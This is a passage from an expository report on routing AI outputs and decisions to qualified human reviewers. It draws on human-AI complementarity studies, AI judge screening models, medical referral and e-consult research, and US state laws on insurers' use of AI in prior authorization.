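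The router combines this record with what it has learned about similar experts, much as the earlier formula treats an affinity score as a few past results. Tailor and colleagues tested it on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, and it still did well as the experts became more varied. They assume that the new expert comes from the same population as the experts in the training data. That is plausible for radiologists with similar training, but much less so for the first physicist to join a review pool.

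### Dividing the work by confidence

A simple way to apply this to AI review is to use only the AI's confidence, as Jain and colleagues did in the fact-checking experiment described in the first section. Their AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how accurate people are on a given sentence. It worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less confident.

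The researchers also gave people AI help with the sentences the router sent them, although the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences. Nine groups each saw a different selection from the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Compared with unassisted raters, those who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Only search results with quoted evidence helped without doing harm. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On the others, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

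In a follow-up, people saw only this evidence, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences. That brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% without help. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part in both.

The gains have mostly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested several confidence rules on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of 952 test items, and the best combination with people was right on 69.3%, a gain of about four items. The rules kept the AI's answer at least 93% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router could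 not have raised accuracy by much more than 8.9 percentage points.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks to leave more room for improvement. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so a router that always picked the correct answer when either had one would have scored 78.0%.

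The routers they tested captured almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the rule that turned out best for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. A router trained on both sides' confidence did not consistently beat taking the more confident answer.

Such a router has to find the items where people are right and the AI is wrong, and confidence is weak evidence of either. Given one question Sonnet answered correctly and one it answered wrongly, Sonnet was more confident about the correct one 73% of the time. Agreement among the three people was a worse guide, at 64%. Adjusting confidence to match average accuracy does not solve this, because a model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing.

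On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One of those tasks was also the only one where people did slightly better than the AI overall, at 83.3% compared with 81.7%. So the AI's confidence was no help in deciding when to ask a person, even on a task where people had something to add.

These experiments used people recruited online, and the routers chose only between the AI and the group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using experts could change the results, especially on advanced science questions. None of these studies has tested the three-way choice in the worked example on real AI output.

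### Routing preference labels

Developers also collect preference labels by having someone read two AI responses and pick the better one. They use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training. AI systems can produce the labels more cheaply and consistently than people, but with biases of their own.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a router to decide which pairs people should label. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 pairs, tried different mixtures of the two, and trained a model to predict how good a reward model each mixture would produce. The router picks the mixture with the best predicted result. Reward models trained on these mixtures did better than those trained only on human or only on AI labels, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets.

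This design does not need a correct answer for each pair, which helps when people reasonably disagree about which response is better. It does need a trusted benchmark for scoring the finished reward model, and errors in that benchmark would affect every routing decision. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex, possibly because people and AI agree on the easy prompts and both struggle with the hardest. If so, sending people the hardest cases would often waste their time.

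### When an AI judge should screen first

An AI can also check outputs before a person does. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this as a system of queues. AI workers produce outputs, and a router sends each one either to an AI judge or straight to a human reviewer. The judge sends every output it approves to human review and returns the rest to the AI workers, who try again. The goal is to get as many outputs as possible through human review.

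In one of their examples, 30% of outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of correct outputs and approves 20% of wrong ones. It therefore approves 69% of all outputs (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), and 91% of those are correct. Per unit of time, such as an hour, the AI workers can produce 100 outputs, the judge can check 90 and each person can check 10.

With five reviewers, human review is the bottleneck. The reviewers pass about 46 outputs an hour if the judge screens everything and 35 if it screens nothing. Ten reviewers can check everything the workers produce and pass 70 an hour. Using the judge at full capacity would then lower the total to about 64, because it would send back roughly six correct outputs an hour for rework.

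| Human reviewers | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|
| Up to 6.2 | Screen everything |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | Screen as much as the judge can handle |
| 7.2 to 10 | Screen less, even with spare judge time (65% of outputs with eight reviewers, 32% with nine) |
| 10 or more | Screen nothing |

Which tasks the judge should screen can also depend on whether people or AI workers are in short supply. Lin and Zhang compare a type of task on which the judge is strict with one on which it is lenient. When people are scarce, the judge should screen the strict type first, because 95% of what it approves there is correct, compared with 85% for the lenient type. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, it should screen the lenient type, because only 16% of its rejections there are mistakes, compared with 28% for the strict type.

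In their model, human reviewers never make mistakes, so the judge can save people time but cannot improve the released outputs. If reviewers instead approved 20% of the wrong outputs they saw and all of the correct ones, about 8% of released outputs would be wrong without screening. With screening, about 2% would be wrong, provided that the errors the judge misses are no harder for people to spot than other errors. An organisation with plenty of fallible reviewers might therefore want to keep the judge, even though following the model would mean dropping it.

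### Where the correct answers come from

Learning to defer depends on past items with known answers. A biopsy may later show whether a diagnosis was right, but there may never be a known answer for a novel research plan or a long argument that no reviewer can fully check.

Organisations may use their best expert's verdict as the correct answer when training the router. In the worked example, the specialist would then appear to be right 100% of the time and score 0.88. If the question has two possible answers and everyone's errors are unrelated, the generalist would agree with the specialist about 80% of the time and the model about 76%, so their scores would fall to 0.78 and 0.76. The router would learn to ask the specialist every time, although the generalist is the better choice, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake.

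Another option is to train on easier items that have answers and hope the result carries over, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Shi and colleagues rescaled the AI's confidence using items from several datasets together, which made it match accuracy more closely on average. Within individual datasets, however, confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points. A router could therefore look well calibrated overall while overestimating the AI's accuracy on one kind of task and underestimating it on another. This is also one reason a fixed confidence threshold can be unstable.

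### When reviewers change

Like off-policy evaluation, these methods assume that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on the router's decisions. In the worked example, the router sends every item of this kind to the generalist. If the extra work leaves the generalist tired or rushed and accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.81, the generalist's score falls to 0.79, below both alternatives, but a router trained on the old data would keep choosing the generalist.

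Practice can make assistance less useful. Between the first and last rounds of the fact-checking experiment, the average accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the evidence that had helped raters before made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were unassisted.

AI advice can reduce people's accuracy on the cases where a router needs them, which are those the AI gets wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups without AI help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who had seen up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it. Groups with either kind of help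 were more accurate when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the split tasks. The researchers caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish cause and effect.

A router trained on verdicts that people reached alone would therefore overestimate how often they will correct the AI once they can see its answer. Training it on verdicts from people who had the same help would fix the estimate, but people would still correct the AI less often than they would have alone. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to have people record their own judgment before they see any advice. The router could also use those judgments to estimate each reviewer's unassisted accuracy, but someone would first have to establish which ones were right.

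## Passing a case on: lessons from medical referral

The routers described so far mostly choose a reviewer before any person has looked at the item. In medicine, the choice often comes later, after a family doctor has examined a patient and decided that someone else should take over. The doctor has to recognise the limits of their knowledge, choose a specialty and send enough information for the specialist to work with. The specialist then accepts the patient, redirects the referral to another clinic, or returns it with advice or a question.

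A reviewer who can only approve or reject an AI output has none of these choices. Suppose the pharmacist in the dosing example realises that they can't judge the statistical argument. If they approve the recommendation, it goes out with its main support unchecked, but if they reject it, they may block a sound one. Either way, the pipeline records a verdict, and a developer who later trains on it can't tell whether the reviewer thought the output was wrong or didn't know.

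Referral has its own failures, and health researchers have measured many of them.

### Reaching the right specialty

Doctors rarely seem to choose a plainly wrong specialty. At San Francisco's public hospital, a gastroenterologist reads each electronic referral to the gastroenterology clinic before anyone books a visit. *Minding the Gaps* (Price and Sewell, 2016) reports that the specialists turned away 16 of 1,304 such referrals (1.2%) because they belonged in another clinic. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (Peeters, Muris and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of 2,585 written questions from family doctors in the Netherlands had gone to the wrong department.

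Studies of "inappropriate" referrals report much higher rates, but they mostly count patients who didn't need a specialist, or didn't need one yet. In *Ear, Nose and Throat (ENT) disease diagnostic error in low-resource health care*, 777 of 1,372 referrals were inappropriate. Clinicians at smaller hospitals could have treated 523 of those patients, and only 3 had a problem unrelated to the ear, nose or throat.

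Who sets the standard also matters. In *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, Díez, Alpañés and colleagues (2026) classed 422 of 1,106 requests to a Spanish hospital department (38.2%) as inadequate. The four assessors were endocrinologists from the department, using criteria the department had written, and they did not measure how often they would have agreed if judging independently. A request could fail on clinical grounds because it contained too little information, described something a family doctor could manage, or fell outside endocrinology. It could also fail on administrative grounds, such as the patient living outside the hospital's area.

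Other hospital specialists did worst by this measure. Of their 472 referrals, 45.6% were inadequate, compared with 36.9% of the 447 in-person referrals from family doctors. But the administrative test for in-person referrals applied only to the specialists. On clinical grounds alone, about 24% of the specialists' referrals were inadequate, a lower rate than the family doctors'.

The low rates of wrong-specialty referrals may be too reassuring, because a specialist who reads a referral sees the problem as the referring doctor described it. If that doctor has misunderstood the problem, the referral can look correct and still go to the wrong field. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a rehabilitation physician and an orthopaedic surgeon together reassessed 485 patients whom a surgeon had already diagnosed, and concluded that 87 (17.9%) had a problem outside the spine. Of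 the 99 patients first diagnosed with a compressed nerve root in the neck, 41 turned out to have a non-spinal problem, most often muscle pain.

Referring doctors often have the diagnosis wrong or incomplete. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a Mayo Clinic study, compared referral and final diagnoses for 286 patients from primary care. The diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (12%), more precise after referral for 188 (66%), and distinctly different for 62 (21%). The study assumed the clinic's final diagnosis was correct. James Naessens, who led the research, said in the Philadelphia Inquirer article *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed* that these patients were unusual because their conditions were serious enough to merit another look. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* used a stricter definition and found a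 lower rate. It counted only diagnostic changes that altered treatment in ways likely to affect the patient's health or prognosis, and found 13 in 120 cases (11%).

Referral worked for the 62 Mayo patients. Their clinicians had the wrong answer but sent them to someone who could find a better one, and reviewers in a review pipeline need to be able to do the same. The more worrying cases are missing from the data. In Becker's Hospital Review's *88% of second opinions from Mayo physicians*, Naessens expresses concern about "the patients we assume are not being referred at all."

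### Information that goes missing on the way

O'Malley and Reschovsky (2011), in *Referral and Consultation Communication Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians*, analysed a national survey of US doctors. American Medical News (2011) reports that 69.3% of the primary care doctors said they sent the patient's history and the reason for the referral all or most of the time, but only 34.8% of specialists said they routinely received this information. Similarly, 80.6% of specialists said they usually sent back their results, but 62.2% of primary care doctors said they got them. These gaps suggest that people who send information overestimate how much of it arrives, though they don't measure how many letters were lost, because the two groups weren't describing the same patients.

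Many referrals also never lead to a visit. *Closing the Referral Loop* (Patel, Schettini and colleagues, 2018) analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule specialist appointments in one large US health system. Only 36,072 (34.8%) ended in a documented, completed appointment, and 38.9% never got an appointment date. Long waits and distance explained part of the gap. Some patients may have had care that the records didn't capture.

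Price and Sewell looked more closely at 266 referrals that had not led to a scheduled appointment. In 86 cases the specialist had decided that advice was enough. In another 80 the specialist had asked for more history or tests and never received them through the system. For 19 of the 49 patients who needed tests, someone had done the tests but nobody had updated the referral. Clinicians never opened 52 of the 266 replies, 40 of which were to clinicians outside primary care, such as those in the emergency department or on the wards.

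For 75 patients, Price and Sewell found no sign in the records that anyone had dealt with the original problem. They judged that 55 of these patients could have come to major harm, for example because intermittent bleeding might have been cancer. They graded how serious the possible outcome was, not how likely it was, and some of these patients had family doctors whose notes they couldn't see. They found no harm that was clearly due to a failure of communication.

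### When a specialist reads the question first

In an electronic consultation, or e-consult, a generalist sends a written question and a specialist answers without seeing the patient. Some hospitals send every referral through such a system, so a specialist can decide which patients need a visit.

New York City's public hospitals introduced eConsults gradually and required a specialist to review each request within 72 hours. *Association of eConsult Implementation With Access to Specialist Care* (Gaye, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) compared the year before and the year after the change at 19 clinics. Specialists resolved 3,074 of 23,529 requests (13%) without a visit, though this ranged from 2.4% to 42.3% between clinics. Among the remaining patients, the share who got an appointment rose from 66.5% to 82.3%, and the average wait fell by 8.2 days. But the share who saw a specialist within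 90 days hardly changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%. Most of the clinics also switched to new medical-records software during the second year, which disrupted scheduling and may have hidden some of the benefit.

A written answer can come much sooner than a visit. In *The impact of electronic consultation*, a study of a Canadian children's hospital, the median wait across nine specialties was 1 day for an e-consult and 132 days for a visit.

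Peeters and colleagues tried to measure how these answers change decisions. Before sending a question, each family doctor had to state whether they would have referred the patient if e-consults hadn't existed. The researchers then checked which patients had visited the hospital department within six months. Adding up their figures for six departments gives the following totals.

| Family doctor's original plan | Referred | Not referred |
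|---|---|---|
| Would have referred | 666 | 803 |
| Would not have referred | 264 | 450 |

For AI review, the 264 extra referrals are at least as interesting as the 803 avoided ones, which are the usual argument for e-consults. Without the e-consult, the doctors would have kept 714 of these patients, and 37% of those ended up seeing a specialist. Asking a question was easy enough that doctors did it even when they didn't think a referral was necessary, and this seems to have helped some patients see a specialist when they otherwise wouldn't have. However, the doctors' original plans were hypothetical, and some patients may have needed a referral later for other reasons.

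A randomised trial gives reason for caution about the avoided referrals. *Understanding the impact of a multispecialty electronic consultation service* assigned 113 primary care providers in Ontario to a year with or without access to e-consults. Referrals to the participating specialties fell significantly in both groups, so researchers without a comparison group could have credited e-consults with a decline that was happening anyway.

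There is less evidence on how e-consults affect patients' health. Díez and colleagues cite one review that found endocrinology e-consults improved blood-sugar control at least as well as visits did, and another, on diabetes, that found mixed effects.

### Language models as referral clerks

Most evaluations of language models in this role compare a model's choice with one a clinician has already made. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a Greek hospital and asked each model to pick one of 15 destinations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' choice 67.1% of the time.

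Claude's results varied widely by destination. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of a clinic's patients and sends it few others. Claude scored 0.87 for ophthalmology but 0.24 for the fast-track clinic, 0.19 for the shock room and 0.02 for orthopaedics. The orthopaedics score probably reflects unfamiliar local rules more than a lack of medical knowledge, since the prompt listed the destinations without explaining which patients this hospital sends to each. Newer models have replaced all seven that were tested, but even a much better model can't apply local rules it hasn't been given. A router for AI outputs would likewise need instructions about what each group of reviewers accepts.

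Models can also rely too heavily on the wrong part of a record. In *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, physicians judged that 43% of GPT-4o's errors in choosing a department came from giving too much weight to the patient's medical history. GPT-4o sent one patient with drowsiness and hallucinations to gastrointestinal surgery because of an earlier stomach cancer. Affinity scores have a similar weakness when most of a text is about one field but the difficulty lies in another.

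Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect standard. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, describes human triage as only moderately accurate and reproducible. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* had no record of the right specialty, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose one from each diagnosis and asked four clinicians to check a subset. A high score in that study would partly reflect one model's agreement with another.

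Tests on new patients are rarer. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies, published up to February 2024, of language-processing software for outpatient referrals. All ten used past referrals, and only two also tested their software on new ones. In one of those two, from Chile, hospital staff chose to use the software to correct human misclassifications.

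*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different step in a randomised trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist they had come to see. Consultations with patients who had used it alone averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 in the control group. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the control reports.

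Those control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so the trial shows that a model-written report is much better than one with almost no information. The chatbot did not choose the specialty, and the trial did not measure whether patients had come to the right one. None of these studies shows that a model in live use gets more patients to the right specialist than staff do.

### A "not my field" option

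Medical practice suggests at least four responses for someone reviewing an AI output.

| Response | When to use it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | The reviewer can judge the whole output | The verdict stands |
| More information needed | The reviewer could judge it with, say, a lab result | Someone supplies the result and the case comes back |
| Question for another field | The reviewer can judge most of it | A specialist answers the question and the first reviewer finishes |
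| Not my field | More information wouldn't help | The router finds someone else |

The third response is equivalent to an e-consult, and the Dutch results support including it. People who don't recognise their limits won't use "not my field", but some may still ask a question if it's quick. An organisation that pays reviewers per verdict would also need to pay them for passing a case on.

Some unnecessary transfers are worth accepting. In the first section's example, correct verdicts rose from 84 to 87 in every 100 when mismatched reviewers passed on half of their 20 items. Suppose matched reviewers, out of caution, also pass on a tenth of their 80 items to other matched reviewers. Then 18 items in every 100 move, and 8 of them (44%) didn't need to. That share looks bad by the standards of the referral studies, but the transfers add only six reviews for each additional correct verdict. A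 manager who discouraged transfers until the necessary and unnecessary ones both halved would save 9 reviews and lose 1.5 correct verdicts.

Letting reviewers mark transfers as urgent is riskier. Family doctors in the Spanish study marked 207 of their 447 in-person referrals as priority, and the assessors agreed with only 86 of those 207 labels. If nearly half the queue is marked urgent, the label does little to help the next reviewer choose where to start.

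The pipeline should also hold an output until someone has reached a verdict. San Francisco's system automatically closed a referral after 180 days without activity. If an AI pipeline released outputs after a similar time limit, each forgotten transfer would become an approval. Redirecting a case straight to the next reviewer, instead of asking the first reviewer to resend it, would remove one chance to forget it.

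Each transfer needs a recorded reason. The three clinical categories in the Spanish study are a useful start because they suggest different fixes. If information was missing, the form needs improving; if the case was too easy, the sender needs guidance; and if the case belonged to another field, there may be a routing error. If pharmacists keep returning recommendations that depend on patient records, the router should start sending those to a statistician as well. Without a convenient way to record transfers, an organisation may not know how many there are. In *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning*, documented referrals between a hospital's clinics rose from about 1 a week to 853 after it introduced an electronic pathway. Much of that increase probably came from referrals that were already happening but had not been recorded.

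The record passed to the next reviewer should list what the first one checked and what remains open. It may be better to hide the first reviewer's opinion of the answer until the second has formed their own, since the second readers in the bladder-cancer study could see the first report and may have leaned towards it.

When a case crosses fields, one person still has to make sure that every part gets an answer. In the Spanish e-consult system, the family doctor keeps responsibility for the patient and decides how to use the specialist's advice. In the dosing example, the pharmacist could do this by approving the dose, sending the statistical argument to a statistician and withholding the final verdict until the reply arrives. But the pharmacist should not overrule the statistician on the statistics. Dutch family doctors followed specialists' advice about referral in only 56.9% of cases, sometimes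 perhaps because they knew the patient better, but a pharmacist has no such advantage over a statistician on a question about statistics.

### Patients come back, but outputs may not

A generalist's mistake in medicine can often be corrected because the patient can come back. In *Intramural Health Care Through Video Consultations and the Need for Referrals*, a study of prison health care, doctors ended 294 of 435 video consultations by asking the patient to consult a doctor again if the symptoms persisted or got worse. When a reviewer wrongly approves an AI output, there may be no similar sign that something is wrong. Faulty software may crash, but if the reduced dose of blood thinner causes a few extra strokes among thousands of patients, no single stroke will reveal the flaw in the statistical argument. An error in training data is even harder to notice because nobody is relying on that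 particular answer to work.

A family doctor can also examine the patient, whereas someone reviewing an AI output often depends on the AI's own account of the problem. It is therefore risky to have the AI write the transfer note. The chatbot in the Chinese trial summarised what patients had told it, but a model summarising its own work could leave out the weak point for the same reason it made the mistake.

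Other differences favour AI review. Sending a digital file doesn't require a patient to travel or take time off work, so the low completion rate for referrals in the US health system probably overstates how many transfers a review pipeline would lose. Several reviewers can also read the same output at once. But replies could go unread and requests for information unanswered just as easily as in medicine.

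As a substitute for the returning patient, an organisation could send a random sample of approved outputs to reviewers from a different field. If 2% of approved outputs contained an error that only these reviewers would notice, and they always noticed it, they would have to check about 150 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Less reliable reviewers would have to check more, and the organisation would first have to guess which other field to ask.

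## Rules that require a qualified reviewer: health-insurance decisions

Medical referral depends on a doctor recognising that someone else should take over. American health insurance leaves less to individual judgement, because many states specify who may refuse to cover a treatment. Legislators have recently begun to add rules on how far insurers may rely on AI when refusing coverage.

These refusals come from utilization review, an insurer's check on whether care is necessary and covered, which often takes place before treatment as prior authorization. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses prior authorization in parts of this federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes the process as a provider's request for provisional confirmation of coverage before treating the patient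 or submitting a claim.

### From request to external review

Suppose a patient has a fractured vertebra, and a surgeon wants to stabilise it with bone cement, a procedure called kyphoplasty. The surgeon's office sends the insurer a request with scans and notes. Software or a nurse compares these with written criteria. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer can approve it without a physician seeing it. Otherwise, a physician who works for the insurer or a contractor usually reviews it and can approve or deny it.

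After a denial, the surgeon can often ask for a "peer-to-peer" discussion with one of the insurer's physicians. The patient can also appeal to the insurer and then to an independent organisation. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* notes that the independent organisation's decision is binding, and that insurers must resolve urgent internal appeals within 72 hours. In ordinary cases, according to *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, a written appeal and an external review typically take 30–45 days each, while a peer-to-peer discussion can often take place within a week. Some insurers offer no peer-to-peer discussion, or offer it only at certain stages.

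Software therefore influences the physician's decision before the physician has read anything. It determines which requests reach a physician and can also determine their order. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* describes a large insurer's model that prioritized for review the requests most likely to be denied. A physician who knows this may start each review expecting to deny the request.

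### What makes a reviewer qualified

States set very different standards for the person who issues a denial. In Arizona, a medical director must sign the denial and explain it, and must hold an active, unrestricted licence to practise medicine in the state, according to *HB 2175*, the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of a recent bill. The requirement does not include a medical specialty.

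The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is stricter. It allows only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. This is close to the first section's definition of expertise because it concerns a particular case and not a whole profession. But the statute gives no test of competence, and its wording could be read as applying the condition only to reviewers who aren't physicians.

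Montana's standard is easier to check. Since January 2026, Montana Code Annotated's *Qualifications of Individuals Making or Reviewing Adverse Determinations* (2025) has required a physician who denies a request, or reviews a grievance about the denial, to belong to a specialty that focuses on diagnosing and treating the patient's condition. Other professionals can deny some requests from members of their own profession if they have experience treating the condition.

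Several other states require the reviewer to be a "clinical peer". Definitions vary, but the term usually means a clinician in the specialty that normally treats the condition, or in a similar specialty. The table shows how each standard applies to a dermatologist who has never treated a spinal fracture.

| Standard | Could the dermatologist deny the kyphoplasty? |
|---|---|
| Any licensed physician (Arizona) | Yes |
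| Competent in the specific clinical issues (California) | Arguably not, but the statute has no test |
| Specialty focused on the condition (Montana) | No |
| Clinical peer | Usually not |

Two of these statutes also include something like the "not my field" response from the previous section. In Montana, a reviewer without experience of the condition must refer the case to a physician with the necessary knowledge. In California, an insurer that needs to consult an expert reviewer can go past the normal deadline, but must tell the patient and the doctor which expert it is consulting and when to expect a decision.

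Even Montana's rule only sets a minimum. The three radiologists in the error-detection study shared a specialty but differed widely in how many errors they caught. A specialty chosen to match the patient's condition can also be wrong for the disputed point. If the surgeon's case for kyphoplasty rests on a new clinical trial, the reviewer may need to understand trial statistics as much as spinal treatment.

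### The 2026 laws on AI

Seven states passed laws in 2026 on how health insurers may use AI or other algorithms in coverage and payment decisions. The dates in the table come from a trade organisation's summary, RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Many of the details come from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

| State | Takes effect | Main rule |
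|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and base decisions on the individual patient |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional must review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it |
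| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer must take part in the review before AI can issue a denial |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The person who denies a request must exercise independent medical judgement |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | A person must review any decision to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed |

How much a reviewer must do can depend on the verb in a state's rule. In Iowa, a clinical peer or another qualified reviewer, depending on who sent the request, must make the decision to deny. Reviewers handling consultations and appeals must also meet the state's specialty and experience requirements. In Georgia, a clinical peer must "participate" in the review, and the AI system must not supersede that person's judgement. An insurer might comply in Georgia with a peer who does much less than Iowa requires.

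Most of these laws focus on denials. Iowa's law lets an AI system approve a request by itself, and California's existing law lets unspecified "health plan personnel" approve one. Another sentence in California's law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed clinician, which, read literally, would include approvals. California, Colorado and Washington require periodic reviews of the tools' accuracy, which provide some check on approvals, but nobody has to look at an individual approval before it takes effect.

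This makes sense in insurance because the treating doctor has already judged the care necessary, so at least one clinician supports any approval. Insurers also save money by denying requests, which gives them a reason to look for approvals they consider mistaken. The AJMC article describes CVS doing this after a predictive model approved more requests for post-acute care than the company thought it should.

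Reviewing only denials also requires far fewer clinicians. Insurers offering Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to traditional Medicare, processed 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million. ACOI, a physicians' association, summarises these figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, in its *Call to Action* (2026). If a clinician needs 15 minutes per request, reviewing every denial would take about 500 full-time clinicians, while reviewing every request would take more than 6,000.

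A reviewer's qualifications matter most for whichever verdict does more harm when it is wrong and is less likely to be challenged afterwards. For most AI output that verdict is approval, whereas in health insurance it is denial. An approved output goes into use, often without any other qualified person having supported it, and the organisation that built or bought the system usually gains from releasing more. If AI oversight copied the insurance rule, only a specialist could reject an AI's dosing recommendation, but anyone, or another AI system, could approve it.

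### Do requests reach the right specialist?

Doctors who deal with insurers tend to doubt that the insurers' reviewers are qualified. IMO Health's *The reality of peer-to-peer reviews*, a software vendor's article, cites a survey in which 16% of physicians felt that the insurer's "peer" had appropriate qualifications or had practised in a similar specialty. The American Medical Association campaigns for doctors to have these discussions with someone in the same specialty. Its *Prior Authorization* page quotes a complaint about calls concerning ear, nose and throat patients: "it's rare the person on the other line can even pronounce otolaryngology."

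This is evidence of widespread frustration, but only weak evidence that reviewers are poorly matched to the cases they review. Physicians remember the calls that went badly, and a reviewer who has just refused a request may seem less qualified than one who granted it.

The outcomes of these discussions are also hard to interpret. Hackensack Meridian Health's *Study Finds Nearly All Peer-to-Peer Reviews for CT and MRI* (2024) reports that when orthopaedic specialists requested a peer-to-peer review of a refused scan, the insurer nearly always approved the scan. The second reviewer may have known more about orthopaedics than the first, the specialist may have supplied a missing detail, or the insurer may approve scans for anyone who takes the trouble to call.

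A study comparing same-specialty reviewers with others on the same requests would be more useful. One may exist, but none is easy to find. *Prior Authorization for Elective Diagnostic Catheterization* comes fairly close. It evaluated a programme that first applied fixed rules to 3,808 orders for a heart procedure and then used discussion between physicians. The researchers tested whether the results varied with the specialty of the doctor who ordered the procedure, not that of the reviewer.

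A study from Taiwan suggests a way to compare reviewers from inside and outside the relevant field. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* used 1,457 cases that 29 anonymous reviewers had judged in 2016 and 58 named reviewers judged again in 2017. An insurer could test the effect of specialty in a similar way by giving each request to one reviewer from the relevant field and one from outside it, and asking a separate panel of specialists for the right answer. If outsiders were wrong on 20% of requests and specialists on 10%, a test with about 200 requests per group would detect the difference four times out of five.

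The panel would have to watch for the bias that Li found in grant review, where reviewers favoured work in their own area. A spinal surgeon may approve more kyphoplasties than a dermatologist because the surgeon recognises the patients who need one, or because the surgeon favours surgery. A higher approval rate among matched reviewers could therefore reflect either expertise or bias.

Matching also can't help with denials that involve no medical judgement. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, which covers plans people buy individually under the Affordable Care Act, insurers gave lack of medical necessity as the reason for only 6% of denied claims. Administrative reasons accounted for 18% and excluded services for 16%. Most of the claims were for care patients had already received, so the proportions may differ for prior authorization.

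### Why overturned denials don't measure reviewer error

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined decisions by 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

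Of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18, and insurers reversed 17 of those. Nobody knows how many of the other 82 were wrong, so the high reversal rate doesn't show that nearly every denial was a mistake. If the appeals reached the right answer, at least 17 of the 100 denials were mistaken, and up to 99 could have been.

The table shows the same calculation for two other kinds of care and for Medicare Advantage as a whole. The inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of specialised hospital. The denial and appeal rates for both come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

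| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
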